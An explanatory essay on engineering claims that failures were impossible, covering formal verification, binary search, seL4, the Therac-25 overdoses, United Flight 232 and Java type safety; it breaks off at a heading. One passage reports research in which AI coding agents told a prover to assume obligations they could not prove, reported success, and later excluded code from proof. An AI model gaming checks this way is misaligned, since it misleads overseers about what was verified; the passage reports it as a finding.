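# Engineering claims that a failure was impossible: how they failed, and what follows for guarantees about AI systems

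## What it means to call a failure structurally impossible

A structural impossibility claim says that a system's design rules out a certain failure, rather than making it rare. For example, engineers claim that a computer with no network connection cannot send its files to an outsider over a network, and that a program that has passed a type checker (software that inspects how a program uses its data) cannot treat a date as a memory address. Such claims come from safety engineering, computer security and formal verification, the branch of computer science in which people write mathematical proofs about programs and have other programs check them.

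A designer who believes a claim that a failure is impossible has little reason to add an alarm or a backup for it, and an operator has little reason to practice responding to it. If the claim is false, they will probably be unprepared when the failure happens.

### The logical form

Most such claims, once someone writes them out in full, turn out to be conditional:

> For every behaviour of the model M, if the assumptions A hold, then the property P holds.

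M is a simplified description of the system. A is the set of assumptions the argument relies on but does not prove. P is the property to be proved, for instance that two trains are never on the same stretch of track. A behaviour is one run of the model, from a starting state through every later step. *Three ways formally verified code can go wrong in practice* (2025), from the newsletter Computer Things, gives a shorter version, in which most proven properties have the form "assuming Y is true, X is also true".

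Calling a failure structurally impossible is a strong claim because it covers every case, and for the same reason testing cannot prove it. Kang and Kim (2026), in *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁*, define a program as safe if there is no input *x* and no step count *s* such that the program, run on *x* for *s* steps, breaks its specification. One bad run refutes the claim that a program is safe, but even a thousand good runs don't show that the next one will be good. A real machine has only finitely many states, at most 2ⁿ for *n* bits of memory, but *n* is in the billions, so nobody can check them all.

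A proof avoids this difficulty by using an invariant, a property of the system's state that holds at the start, that every step preserves, and that rules out the failure. Each of these conditions concerns a single state or a single step, so a person can prove it from the code without following any run to its end. Together they cover every run, by induction on the number of steps. Turing's undecidability theorem, which people sometimes cite as an obstacle, does not prevent such proofs. It shows that no single procedure can sort all programs into safe and unsafe, but as Kang and Kim point out, a particular program can still have a proof.

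The result is a fact about M. It also holds for the machine on the factory floor only if four conditions are met, and the safety proof doesn't establish any of them. The proof must be valid, everything the real system can do must correspond to something M can do, the assumptions must be true of the real system for as long as anyone relies on it, and P must express what people meant by "safe". Kang and Kim give a very similar list: a sound proof checker, a consistent logical theory, definitions that capture the intended meaning, and a model that matches the deployed system.

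### A small example: binary search

Binary search is a standard method for finding a number in a sorted list. The program looks at the middle entry. If that entry is too small, the program discards it and everything to its left; if it is too large, the program discards it and everything to its right. Then it repeats the step on what remains.

A binary search for 31 in the list 3, 8, 12, 19, 27, 31, 44 starts with the middle entry, 19. This is too small, so 27, 31 and 44 remain. The middle of these is 31, so the search succeeds after checking two entries. The proof that this always works relies on the invariant that if the number is in the list, it is in the part that remains. Discarding half the list preserves this invariant only because the list is sorted, so everything to the left of a too-small entry is also too small.

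If two entries are swapped, so that the list reads 3, 31, 12, 19, 27, 8, 44, a second search for 31 gives the wrong answer. The middle entry is still 19, so the program discards the left half, which now contains 31. It then checks 8 and 44 and reports that 31 is absent. The proof is still correct, because it covers only sorted lists and this list is unsorted. A false assumption removes the guarantee but doesn't necessarily cause a failure. A search for 19 in the same list finds it at the first step, so a user who tested only that number would not notice a problem.

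Any textbook says that binary search needs a sorted list, but another assumption behind the program went unnoticed for about twenty years. In *Extra, Extra*, Bloch (2006) describes how the computer scientist Jon Bentley proved a binary search correct in the book *Programming Pearls* and then tested it. To find the middle, the program adds the lowest and highest remaining positions and halves the sum, which assumes that the sum fits in an integer. In Java, the language of Bloch's own version, a standard integer cannot exceed 2³¹ − 1, about 2.1 billion, and a larger sum wraps round to a negative number. The program then tries to read an entry at a negative position and crashes. This takes a list of roughly a billion entries, which was inconceivable in the 1980s but common at Google by 2006. Bloch had put the same error into Java's standard library, where it remained for about nine years before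 it broke somebody's program.

Whether Bentley proved the wrong property or relied on a false assumption is partly a matter of taste. We can say that his proof was about unbounded integers while the program used machine integers, or that the proof assumed no sum would overflow. Computer Things accepts either description, and the distinction is also unclear in several of the larger cases.

### Five terms

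A *model* is the simplified description of a system to which a proof or safety analysis applies. Every model must leave things out, because a complete description would be as hard to reason about as the world. *The Limits of Correctness* (Smith, 1985) opens with an omission that might have started a war. On 5 October 1960, the American early-warning station at Thule, Greenland, indicated that a large group of Soviet missiles was heading for the United States. The radar signals were reflecting off the moon, which had risen, and the designers had not foreseen this. Those assessing the threat thought an attack very unlikely, partly because Khrushchev was in New York, and no counter-attack followed. Smith argues that a proof of the warning program would not have prevented the alarm, because such proofs relate a program to a model, and there was no theory of how the model relates to the world.

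An *assumption* is something an argument depends on but does not prove. Some assumptions are stated in the theorem, like the sorted list, and others are noticed only when they fail, like the size of integers. The developers of seL4, a microkernel (the small innermost part of an operating system), list theirs in *What the Proofs Assume*. The proofs depend on the hardware working as the formal model predicts and on about 340 lines of hand-written assembly code being correct on ARM processors. The developers acknowledge that one assumption on the list is false. The proof that secrets do not leak assumes that the model includes every channel through which information can flow, but the model omits timing. The proof is still valid, but its conclusion holds only for the channels in the model.

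A *specification* states exactly which property a system is shown to have. In formal verification, "correct" means only that the code meets its specification. Computer Things gives the example of a function that should add one to a number but subtracts one instead. If the specification requires only that the function take an integer and return an integer, the function is provably correct.

The *trusted base* is the hardware, software and people that must behave correctly for the guarantee to hold. The NIST glossary entry *trusted computing base (TCB)*, from the US standards institute, is narrower and lists the hardware, firmware and software that together enforce a security policy. People belong in the base because an operator who skips a step can undo a guarantee, just as a faulty chip can.

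The *verification boundary* separates the parts of a system that a proof covers from the parts that users take on trust. The boundary can move. The seL4 proofs cover the C source code, and on some processor types they also cover the binary code that the machine executes, so users of those processors don't have to trust the compiler. The proofs still don't cover about 1,200 lines of start-up code.

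In *The Prover Is the Judge*, Philipp (2026) had AI coding agents write security software in SPARK, a programming language designed for proof. The proof tools proved all 49,280 proof obligations, which are the separate facts that had to be shown, but the software still had defects. In the module for SSH, a protocol for secure remote login, the agent swapped two fields in the formula for session keys. Every proof went through and the opening handshake appeared to work, but the first encrypted packet failed against an independent implementation. The specification for that module required only that it have no run-time errors, such as overflow, so no proof obligation covered the order of the fields.

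Philipp also reports that an agent evaded obligations it could not prove by instructing the prover to assume them, then reported success. It took human review to catch this. Philipp's instructions to the agents now forbid it, but the agents then excluded many stretches of code from the proof instead. Either change leaves fewer open obligations but reduces what the proof establishes. A count of completed proofs is therefore weak evidence by itself. A reader also needs to know what the specification demanded and which code the proof covered.

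### Three meanings of "impossible"

Engineers use the word for three claims that need different evidence.

In the strictest use, calling a failure impossible means that a theorem rules it out: given assumptions A, no run of the model M violates the property P. If the real system fails anyway, bad luck can't be the explanation. Either the proof was invalid, or M, A or P did not match the real system. The seL4 developers consider an error in their proof checker very unlikely and advise anyone worried about the proof to worry about the assumptions.

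More often, the claim means that the parts and their arrangement leave no way for the failure to happen. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) sets a demanding standard for such claims in a safety guide on the design of nuclear power plants. It accepts a sequence of events as physically impossible only if the laws of nature, acting on the inherent characteristics of the reactor, prevent it. The demonstration may not rely on active components or operator actions, and according to the guide it succeeds in practice only in very specific cases. Many ordinary claims that a design "cannot" fail would not meet this standard, because they depend on active components, such as a valve that has to close, or on operator actions, such as staff following a rule.

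The third use is for events so improbable that people ignore them. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), in *System Design and Analysis* (2024), defines an "extremely improbable" failure condition as one that nobody anticipates during the total operational life of all airplanes of a type, with an average probability on the order of one in a billion per flight hour or less. If the airplanes of one type fly 100 million hours in total, a condition exactly at the limit would occur 0.1 times on average, which is low enough to ignore. A hundred different conditions at the limit would together occur ten times on average. Designs may be much safer than the limit requires, but it still matters whether "improbable" describes one failure or all of them together. The IAEA guide asks designers who argue from probability to check the total against any target they have claimed.

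The FAA circular also lets engineers exclude some failures without calculating their probability. Engineers must normally assume that any single part can fail. But they may treat a failure as not foreseeable if any knowledgeable and experienced person would conclude that it would not occur, and it then no longer counts as a failure under the rule. This decision rests on expert agreement, and the circular does not allow probabilistic methods in making it. Engineers then treat the excluded failure in their analysis the same way as one that is physically impossible.

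Official terms do not always show whether an engineer has defended the claim that a failure is physically impossible or only that it is extremely unlikely. The IAEA uses "practically eliminated" both for sequences that are physically impossible and for those that are extremely unlikely "with a high level of confidence". It prefers a demonstration of physical impossibility, but accepts one of extreme unlikelihood where impossibility cannot be shown. According to its guide, some countries instead use the terms "incredibility of failure" or "non-breakable component".

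A single counterexample refutes the claim that a theorem applies to a system, or a claim about a design. It does not strictly refute an estimate of one in a billion, since rare events do occur, but it is a good reason to ask whether the people who made the estimate left out a cause. None of the three claims accounts for the chance that the argument behind it is flawed.

### How the cases were chosen

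The cases are a radiation therapy machine, an airliner's hydraulic systems, the programming language Java, software sandboxes, air-gapped networks and formally verified software. Each meets three conditions: a documented claim that a failure could not happen, or documented reliance on its not happening; a documented failure; and a false premise in the argument, identified by investigators or researchers.

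This procedure selects only impossibility claims that failed, so the cases can show how such claims fail but not how often.

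## The Therac-25 radiation machine, 1985–1987

The Therac-25 was a radiation machine for treating cancer, made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), a state-owned company. Hospitals in the United States and Canada installed eleven of the machines. Between June 1985 and January 1987, they gave six patients massive overdoses, and three died from the effects. During that time, AECL told three hospitals that the overdoses they suspected were not possible.

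Leveson and Turner (1993), in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*, reconstructed the events from lawsuits, letters and regulators' files. They could not get details of how AECL had developed the software, so some of their account is inference.

### The hazard

The Therac-25 produced a narrow, intense beam of electrons and used it in two ways. For shallow tumors, magnets spread the beam to a safe concentration and the electrons treated the patient directly. For deeper tumors, the beam struck a target and produced X-rays, which passed through a cone-shaped filter called a flattener to make the dose uniform. The flattener absorbed so much radiation that X-ray treatment needed a beam current about 100 times as strong as electron treatment did.

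The equipment for both modes sat on a turntable, which rotated the right parts into the beam's path. In a third position the turntable held only a mirror and a light for lining up the patient, and the beam was supposed to stay off. The basic hazard was a beam of X-ray strength without the target and flattener in its path.

AECL's earlier Therac-20 also had two modes. It guarded against this hazard with independent electronic circuits that monitored the beam and with mechanical interlocks, which physically prevent a machine from running in an unsafe state. The hardware could work without a computer, which was added only for convenience. For the Therac-25, AECL decided not to duplicate all of these protections. Software both moved the turntable and checked that it was in the right place. One programmer had written the software over several years, starting from the code of an even older machine,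 the Therac-6.

### The fault tree of March 1983

AECL analyzed the safety of the Therac-25 with a fault tree, a diagram that starts from an accident and works backward to its possible causes. When any one of several causes would be enough, the analyst adds their probabilities to get an approximate total. When several causes must occur together, the analyst multiplies their probabilities, provided the causes are independent. The result leaves out any cause the analyst didn't list.

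In its fault tree, AECL gave "Computer selects wrong energy" a probability of 10⁻¹¹, or one in 100 billion, and "Computer selects wrong mode" a probability of 4 × 10⁻⁹. Leveson and Turner found no justification for either number in AECL's report, and they quote no unit. If the first figure was per treatment, a machine giving 100 treatments a day would select the wrong energy about once in three million years.

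The report explicitly assumed that extensive testing had reduced programming errors, and it left any remaining errors out of the analysis. It also assumed that software does not wear out, and that computer errors come from faulty hardware or from random disturbances such as alpha particles. Software does not wear out, but it can contain mistakes from the first day. AECL's quality assurance manager later told users that the testing had amounted to 2,700 hours, and under questioning explained that this meant hours of use.

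Given these assumptions, the computer could select the wrong energy only if its hardware malfunctioned. The figure of 10⁻¹¹ was therefore at best an estimate of hardware faults, and it could be no more reliable than the assumption that the program had no dangerous errors. Someone who saw only the label on the box would have thought the figure covered every cause.

### The first three overdoses

In June 1985 a patient in Marietta, Georgia, felt a "red-hot sensation" during treatment and told the technician that he had burned her. He said this was not possible. The hospital's physicist, Tim Still, later estimated that she had received one or two doses of 15,000 to 20,000 rads (a unit of absorbed radiation), compared with about 200 in a typical treatment. He says he asked AECL whether the machine could run in electron mode without spreading the beam, and that its engineers called back three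 days later to say it could not.

The next overdose, in Hamilton, Ontario, in July, led to an investigation. AECL's engineers could not reproduce the fault but suspected one of the small switches that reported the turntable's position. They redesigned the switch system to tolerate a single failure and added a software check. AECL then told hospitals that its analysis indicated an improvement "by at least five orders of magnitude", a factor of 100,000. But in its final incident report to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the company wrote that it could not be firm about the exact cause.

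While AECL was unsure what had caused the Hamilton overdose, it could not have known whether the new switches made the machine 100,000 times safer. Repairing one cause removes only the risk from that cause. If the switches had accounted for 99 percent of the risk, perfect switches would have made the machine 100 times safer. For an improvement of 100,000 times, all the other causes together could have contributed no more than one part in 100,000 of the risk. Leveson and Turner guess that the figure came from combining the failure probability of a switch, typically 10⁻⁵, with the other interlocks. They also think that a software error probably caused the overdose, in which case AECL repaired the wrong part.

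In December 1985 a patient in Yakima, Washington, developed a striped reddening of the skin after treatment on a machine that AECL had already modified. The staff suspected her heating pad and X-rayed it, but its wires did not match the stripes. AECL replied to their letter with two pages of technical reasons why neither a malfunction nor an operator error could have done the damage. It added that there had apparently been no similar injuries, although it had investigated the Hamilton accident seven months earlier. The Yakima physicist later wrote that, because of the improvement AECL had claimed, "we did not believe that there could have been any accelerator malfunction".

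AECL included this same calculation in its evidence that its machine could not have caused the burn, according to *Medical Devices*, an appendix to Leveson's book *Safeware* (1995). AECL thus used a claim about how much rarer a failure had become to support a claim that it could not happen.

### Tyler, March and April 1986

On March 21, 1986, a man came to the East Texas Cancer Center in Tyler for his ninth treatment, an electron dose of 180 rads to the upper back. The operator typed "x" for X-ray, a common slip because most treatments used X-rays. She moved the cursor up, changed the "x" to "e", and pressed the return key several times to accept the other entries. The screen showed that the entries were verified and the beam was ready. When she turned the beam on, the machine stopped and displayed "Malfunction 54", which the center's manuals did not explain. The display showed that only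 6 of the 202 units she had requested had been delivered.

The operator was used to harmless stoppages, so she pressed the key to proceed. The patient had felt something like an electric shock and was getting up to find help when the second burst came. She could not see or hear him, because the video monitor was unplugged and the audio monitor did not work. The machine's dose reading was low because the radiation had saturated the sensors. Later simulations put the patient's dose at 16,500 to 25,000 rads in less than a second, over an area of about a centimeter, and he died five months after the accident.

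Two AECL engineers tested the machine for a day and could not reproduce the malfunction. One of them reportedly said that the Therac-25 could not overdose a patient. The center's physicist, Fritz Hager, says AECL also told him that it knew of no overexposures. The engineers suggested an electrical problem instead, but an independent engineering firm found none. The machine's calibration was also satisfactory, so the center put it back into service on April 7.

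Four days later the same operator made the same correction before treating another man, for skin cancer on the side of his face. The machine showed Malfunction 54 again, and the patient died on May 1. This time Hager took the machine out of service immediately and worked with the operator, who remembered exactly what she had done. They found that the malfunction appeared only when someone edited the prescription quickly. AECL's engineer could not reproduce it either until Hager explained that the edit had to be quick. Two days after the accident, AECL measured a dose of 25,000 rads.

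The fault was a race condition, an error that depends on the timing of tasks running at the same time. After an operator chose a mode, the program spent about eight seconds setting the magnets that steered the beam, but it checked for changes to the prescription only at the start of that period. If the operator changed the mode from X-rays to electrons and returned to the bottom of the screen within those eight seconds, one task moved the turntable to the electron position while another left the beam at its X-ray settings. The program did not check for this mismatch.

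*NeuroSymbolic Robustness Analysis for Discrete Systems with Respect to Transition Deviations* (2026) models the machine and its operator as a set of states and transitions. The model satisfies its safety property if the operator chooses a mode, confirms it and fires the beam, in that order. The property also holds under some departures from this sequence, such as repeated presses of the enter key, but not when the operator selects the mode again. A proof that assumed the normal sequence would therefore not have covered operators who corrected a typing mistake. The researchers knew which accident they were modeling, so their result doesn't show that an analyst in 1983 would have thought to include the correction.

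### The repair

On April 15 AECL sent hospitals a letter asking them to remove the cap from the cursor-up key and tape the switch contacts open. The FDA objected that the letter described neither the defect nor the hazard. On May 2 it declared the machine defective and demanded a correction plan. In September AECL wrote that its plan improved safety "by many orders of magnitude" and virtually eliminated the possibility of lethal doses like those at Tyler.

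Hospitals had not yet received the changes when, on January 17, 1987, a second patient at Yakima received perhaps 8,000 to 10,000 rads instead of 86. He died in April. A different software error caused the overdose. During set-up, the program skipped its check of the turntable whenever a counter was zero. Each pass added one to the counter, which could not hold a number above 255, so every 256th pass returned it to zero. The operator gave the set-up command just as the counter returned to zero, and the beam came on with the turntable in the mirror position. Like Bloch's binary search, the program relied on a number staying within a range that nothing enforced. Correcting the Tyler error would not have affected the counter, though an AECL manager said that the planned changes as a whole would have prevented the accident.

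The FDA no longer accepted a repair that relied on finding the software errors. In an internal memo in February 1987, FDA staff wrote that it was impossible for the agency's device center to find all the ways the software could fail. The agency required a hardware interlock on the turntable and asked AECL to recommend that hospitals stop routine treatment until the repairs were complete. The final plan, in July, included an independent sensor for the turntable's position and a circuit that shut off the beam after a single excessive pulse, whatever the software did.

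A consultant to the Hamilton clinic had recommended such a sensor in September 1985, and Canadian regulators had asked for one that November. Four of the six overdoses came after the consultant's report. The sensor might not have prevented all four, because the beam settings at Tyler were also wrong.

AECL also commissioned a new safety analysis, which assigned every software failure a rate of 10⁻⁴ per hour, based on the machine's record. Leveson and Turner doubt that a single number can describe every kind of software error, but the analysis did allow for such errors. An outside consultant inspected the code for spreading the beam and selecting its energy and found no way for it to go wrong. Because the code was complex and time was short, the inspection could not give high confidence, and AECL added hardware interlocks for both functions.

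### The same error in the Therac-20

After the Tyler accidents, Frank Borger, a physicist at a University of Chicago radiation center, wondered whether the center's Therac-20 had the same problem. Whenever a new class of students began using it, its fuses and breakers tripped, sometimes three times a week. Borger found that certain ways of editing the prescription caused the trips, which he traced to the same software error. But on the Therac-20 the independent circuits kept the beam from turning on, and Leveson and Turner report no injuries.

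This comparison is unusually good evidence of the interlocks' value. It covers only the Tyler error, and the two machines differed in other ways, but it is clear why the outcomes differed. Circuits on the older machine blocked the beam, while the newer machine relied on software to do so.

The Therac-20's record could mislead people because its years of use without injury were evidence about the software and the interlocks together. AECL reused some of that software in the Therac-25 without all of the interlocks, and its quality assurance manager apparently did not know that the new machine contained Therac-20 routines. Leveson (2017) argues in *The Therac-25* that software is safe or unsafe only in a particular system. The interlocks had also hidden the software error, since a blown fuse was a nuisance that gave nobody a reason to inspect the program.

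### The false premise and the delay

AECL's argument failed because it assumed that the software contained no dangerous errors, and therefore that only a hardware fault could cause an overdose. The fault tree stated part of this assumption explicitly, but the engineers who later investigated the accidents seem to have taken it for granted. They looked for a faulty switch after the Hamilton accident and an electrical fault after the first Tyler accident.

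Hager discovered the race condition about ten months after Still's question to AECL, and by then five patients had received overdoses. He found it within days of the second Tyler accident, but unlike the others, he had two accidents with the same error code and an operator who could repeat her keystrokes.

The belief that an overdose was impossible was one of several reasons for the delay. The dose readings were wrong, the program kept little record of what it had done, and US rules at the time did not require hospitals to report injuries to the manufacturer or the FDA. The belief made these problems worse. An operator involved in one of the overdoses testified that her training had mentioned "so many safety mechanisms" that she thought an overdose virtually impossible, which made it easier to press the key and proceed. When doctors attributed a burn to another cause, it did not count as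 an accident, so the next hospital to ask could be told there had been no accidents. The Yakima staff recorded their first patient's injury as "cause unknown". They recognized it as a probable overdose only in February 1987, after a second patient treated in the same room had the same striped burn.

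## The three hydraulic systems of United Airlines Flight 232, 1989

The DC-10 airliner had the kind of duplicated hardware that AECL left out of the Therac-25. Three separate hydraulic systems moved its control surfaces, the hinged panels on the wings and tail that steer an airplane. Any one system was meant to be enough to fly and land the airplane. On July 19, 1989, the failure of one engine disabled all three systems on United Airlines Flight 232, and the airplane crashed at Sioux City, Iowa.

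The crash killed 112 of the 296 people on board. The official count in the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Aircraft Accident Report* (1990) is 111, because US rules classed a passenger who died 31 days later as seriously injured.

### Why three systems seemed enough

A hydraulic system pumps fluid through pipes to pistons, which push the control surfaces. The DC-10 had no manual backup, so its pilots could move the surfaces only if at least one system kept its fluid and held pressure.

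Douglas Aircraft Company, the manufacturer, took care to keep the three hydraulic systems from failing together. Each system had its own fluid and drew its power from a different engine, one under each wing and one in the tail. Each engine drove two pumps, either of which could run its system alone. If an engine stopped, a motor could transfer power to its system from another system without mixing their fluids. Douglas also kept the pipes apart, with system 1 running along the left side of the fuselage and system 3 along the right. It ended the system 3 pipes short of the rearmost part of the tail to limit their exposure to fragments from the tail engine. But all three systems moved control surfaces in the tail, so all three had pipes near that engine.

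Alfred Haynes (1991), the captain of Flight 232, recalled that the designers had put the odds of losing all three systems at one in a billion and everyone was confident it would not happen. The day after the crash, an aviation safety expert told a reporter that engineers had calculated such a loss would happen "something like once every 300 years", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Fear of Flying*. Like the numbers in AECL's fault tree, these figures are hard to interpret without units. One in a billion per flight differs from one in a billion per flight hour, and "once every 300 years" depends on how many airplanes are flying.

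### Multiplying three small probabilities

One way to arrive at a figure like one in a billion is to suppose that each system fails on one flight in a thousand, and to multiply. In full, the probability of losing systems A, B and C on the same flight is

> P(A fails) × P(B fails, given that A has failed) × P(C fails, given that A and B have failed).

If the failures are independent, losing A does not change the probability of losing B or C, so each factor is 1/1,000 and the product is one in a billion. But if whatever broke A is likely to have broken B and C as well, the second and third factors may be close to 1, and one in a billion would be far too low.

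Engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which one event disables several safeguards that they had counted as independent. Even a rare common cause can account for most of the risk. Suppose that, in addition to the separate failures, one flight in ten million suffers an event that destroys all three systems. The probability of losing all three is then about one in ten million, roughly 100 times the one in a billion obtained by multiplying the separate failure probabilities. Adding a fourth system of the same kind would cut that product to one in a trillion, but the total probability would hardly change, because the common cause would remain.

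Records from airliners in service show a similar gap between calculated and actual failure rates. *Common Cause Failures* (2008), course notes on aircraft safety by R.G.W. Cherry & Associates, gives the example of an airliner with three channels for generating electricity. Each channel failed on about 9.5 flights in 10,000. Assuming the channels fail independently, cubing that rate gives about 8.6 × 10⁻¹⁰, or one total failure in 1.2 billion flights, but total failures were several hundred times more frequent. Failure rates for hydraulic systems also differed significantly from those calculated this way. Undetected faults can contribute to such a gap, but the firm attributes it mainly to channels that were not fully independent.

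Sometimes the common cause is a weakness that similar parts share. NASA's *Multi Purpose Habitat PRA Training* gives the example of two valves of similar design and manufacture, working in the same conditions. Using different kinds of equipment can help with that, but it helps less against an outside event, such as a fire or a burst engine, that damages whatever is nearby. Protection against those events depends on where the parts are and what shields them.

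### "Extremely remote"

The FAA, which regulates US aviation, raised the danger of a burst engine before it approved the DC-10. In January 1970 it imposed a special condition requiring the airplane to have design features that would minimize hazardous damage if an engine rotor (the spinning part) failed. Douglas, the manufacturer, replied in July that it had isolated and arranged the engines and their associated systems so that the probability of one failure adversely affecting the others was "extremely remote". The FAA accepted this 16 days later.

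At the time, the FAA had published no guidance on how widely fragments might scatter or how much energy they would carry. It did not publish any until March 1988, almost 20 years after engines of this type came into use. That guidance assumed that a third of a broken disk would strike the airplane, and the NTSB found its predictions inconsistent with the damage to Flight 232.

A more general rule required that no single failure or probable combination of failures in an engine installation jeopardize the safe operation of the airplane. But under the version in force when the NTSB reported, manufacturers did not need to consider the failure of a structural element if the probability of that failure was extremely remote. The rule's wording gave no number for "extremely remote".

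The exception made some sense, since nobody can provide a spare for every structural part. But once an analyst excludes a part's failure, the analysis also leaves out what that failure would do to the rest of the airplane. If the part would cut three sets of pipes when it broke, the analyst still treats the pipes as independent. The NTSB did not find that Douglas had used this exception for the part that broke on Flight 232, and the special condition required the company to plan for a rotor failure anyway. In both cases, though, a judgment that a failure was extremely remote could replace an analysis of what would happen next.

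### The fan disk

The tail engine's fan disk, a 370-pound titanium wheel that held the large blades at the front, broke after 15,503 flights. General Electric, which made the engine, had calculated that a disk could make at least 54,000 flights before a crack began. The FAA had divided this by three and set a limit of 18,000.

The calculation assumed a disk with no defects, much as AECL's fault tree assumed a program with no dangerous errors. Most of a sound disk's life passes before any crack forms, but a disk that starts with a flaw can skip that phase. Dividing by three gave a margin on the life of sound disks but did not allow for flawed ones.

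The flaw in this disk formed in 1971, when a small area of the molten titanium absorbed too much nitrogen and set hard and brittle. General Electric's ultrasonic inspection did not detect it, and may not have been able to, because the method depends on cracks or voids around such a spot. The company also etched the disk with acid, which reveals surface flaws, but did so before cutting the disk to its final shape. The NTSB concluded that the same test on the finished disk would have made the flaw apparent.

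A crack started at the flaw very early in the disk's life and grew with each flight. Over 17 years, inspectors checked the disk six times with a fluorescent dye that seeps into cracks and glows under ultraviolet light. United's engine shop did the last check 760 flights before the accident, when the crack was about half an inch long. Investigators later found chemicals from the dye inside the crack, which meant the inspector had missed the crack even though the dye had entered it. The crack was in the disk's central hole, where the cable holding up the disk hid part of the surface. Inspectors also rarely found cracks in that area and may have given it only a cursory look. The NTSB listed the probable cause as United's failure to adequately consider human limitations in its inspection procedures.

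### July 19, 1989

Flight 232 was cruising at 37,000 feet when the disk broke apart. Its pieces burst through the steel ring around the fan, which General Electric had designed to absorb roughly the energy of one loose blade. Fragments cut the pipes of systems 1 and 3 in the right side of the tail, leaving traces of titanium on the broken ends. The break-up also tore away some of the parts and hoses of system 2, whose pumps sat on the tail engine, directly below the fan. All three systems lost their fluid, so the backup pumps and motors had nothing to pump.

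The crew still had the two wing engines. They could turn the airplane by increasing thrust on one side and partly control its pitch by changing thrust on both. Dennis Fitch, a DC-10 instructor traveling as a passenger, came forward to work the throttles. The nose rose and fell in a cycle of about a minute, and a change in thrust could take 20 to 40 seconds to have its full effect, so the crew had to correct for movements well before they happened. They kept the airplane flying for 44 minutes and reached the runway. It came down at about 215 knots, descending much too fast, and the right wing dropped just before touchdown. The airplane broke up and caught fire, and smoke killed 35 of the passengers.

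### No procedure, and whether one would have helped

The crew had no procedure to follow. The NTSB found that Douglas, the FAA and United had all considered a total loss of hydraulic control "so remote as to negate any requirement for an appropriate procedure". Pilots practiced in the simulator for the loss of two systems, with the third still working. When the crew radioed United's maintenance center for help, the staff could not tell them anything they didn't already know.

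The NTSB's tests do not support blaming the deaths on this lack of preparation. Investigators programmed a DC-10 simulator to behave like the damaged airplane, checked it against the flight recorder, and asked airline captains, instructors and test pilots to fly it. The pilots could control the speed, direction, touchdown point or rate of descent separately, but controlling them all at once was virtually impossible. The NTSB concluded, and Haynes agreed, that training could not have prepared a crew to land safely in this condition. The NTSB also concluded that the airplane could not have landed successfully on a runway, and said that the crew's performance had "greatly exceeded reasonable expectations".

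This is good evidence that having a procedure would not have made a safe landing possible. It is weaker evidence that preparation would have been useless, since preparation might still have made the crash more survivable. In April 1990, Douglas sent airlines some advice drawn from the simulator flights, such as adding power just as the nose begins to fall. Haynes's crew had to discover such things by trying them. Haynes gave much of the credit to United's training in how crews share information and decisions, which did not depend on anyone having foreseen this failure.

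The NTSB thought, in retrospect, that Douglas should have better protected the hydraulic systems from engine debris. One member, Jim Burnett, dissented from the statement of probable cause because it did not blame the design and the FAA's approval of it. He thought a burst rotor was foreseeable, and that its rarity did not excuse Douglas or the FAA from taking practical steps to limit the damage. As evidence, he cited how readily Douglas had modified the airplane after the accident.

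Earlier accidents had also shown that one failure could disable several hydraulic systems. In 1981 the fan of a Lockheed L-1011's tail engine broke loose over New Jersey and disabled three of the airplane's four systems. In 1985 a Boeing 747 lost all four when a badly repaired bulkhead burst, and it crashed in Japan, killing more than 500 people. If hydraulic systems failed independently, even one such event would be extremely unlikely.

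### What changed

Douglas announced a modification within two months of the accident, and in July 1990 the FAA required airlines to fit it to every DC-10 within a year. The main part was a valve in system 3, ahead of the tail, that would close automatically if the system began to lose fluid and keep the remaining fluid for the parts farther forward. A crew with the same damage as Flight 232 would lose the elevators, which normally raise and lower the nose, but could still tilt the whole horizontal tail slowly and use some of the wing panels. Flight tests showed that this gave acceptable, though limited, control. The NTSB noted that the change gave no extra protection if a wing engine burst and damaged the hydraulics, and that nobody knew how vulnerable the DC-10 was to that.

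The NTSB saw no inherent safety advantage in adding more hydraulic systems. It recommended research into backup controls with a different source of power. An industry task force went further and looked for ways to control an airplane after the loss of all its normal systems, "regardless of the probability of such loss". For engine parts, the NTSB wanted airlines to assume that a flaw just too small to detect was already present, and to schedule inspections according to how fast it would grow.

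The certification rules took much longer to change. In 2022 the FAA proposed a definition of "single failure" that includes any set of failures that cannot be shown to be independent. By that definition, the loss of all three hydraulic systems was a single failure. Under the FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024), engine installations must meet the same general safety criteria as most other systems. The new wording, quoted in the FAA's *AC 25.901-1*, drops the exception for structural elements but exempts the effects of a burst rotor from the general limits on how likely a dangerous failure may be. Manufacturers must instead take precautions to minimize the hazard, so they do not have to claim that a burst rotor could never bring down an airplane.

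## Type safety in Java, 1996–2016

AECL and Douglas backed their claims with judgments of how unlikely a failure was. Sun Microsystems, which released the programming language Java in the mid-1990s, aimed for a stronger guarantee by designing the language's rules to make certain failures impossible, whatever a program's author intended. Researchers tried to prove that the rules did so. The goal was type safety, which means that a program can perform on each piece of data only the operations that that data's type allows.

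### How Java let a browser run a stranger's code

Early web browsers could run applets, small Java programs that arrived with a web page. The user usually didn't know who had written them. An operating system normally keeps programs apart by giving each its own region of memory, and the processor enforces the boundaries. But an applet ran in the same region as the Java Virtual Machine (JVM), the software that executes Java programs, so Java used type checking to protect the JVM's data instead.

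*Type Safety*, a section of Gary McGraw and Edward Felten's book *Securing Java* (1999), gives an example of what could go wrong without type safety. A calendar program has a class (a type that a programmer defines) called Alarm, whose "turn on" operation sets the first field of an Alarm object to "true". Java's library has a class called Applet, and the first field of an Applet object records whether the applet may use files on the disk. If a program applied "turn on" to an Applet object, it would give itself access to the user's files.

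The JVM could prevent this by labeling every object with its class and checking the label before every operation, but that would be slow. Java instead does most of the checking in advance. A part of the JVM called the bytecode verifier inspects the compiled program before it runs, and the JVM then omits the checks whose results the verifier has already worked out. The argument that this is safe has four steps:

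1. The verifier accepts only well-typed programs, in which every operation suits the type of the data it applies to.
2. While a well-typed program runs, its data always have the types that the verifier worked out. A type system with this property is called sound.
3. The program therefore can't treat a number as a memory address or read past the end of an array, and it can't touch the private fields of other objects.
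4. The object that decides whether a program may open a file keeps its settings in private fields, and every route to the disk goes through it. An applet therefore can't read files without permission.

Each step relies on the one before it, so a small mistake in type checking could expose the whole computer. McGraw and Felten write in *Securing Java* that every type safety violation they had seen gave untrusted applets an opportunity to escape Java's restrictions.

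### A proof for part of the language

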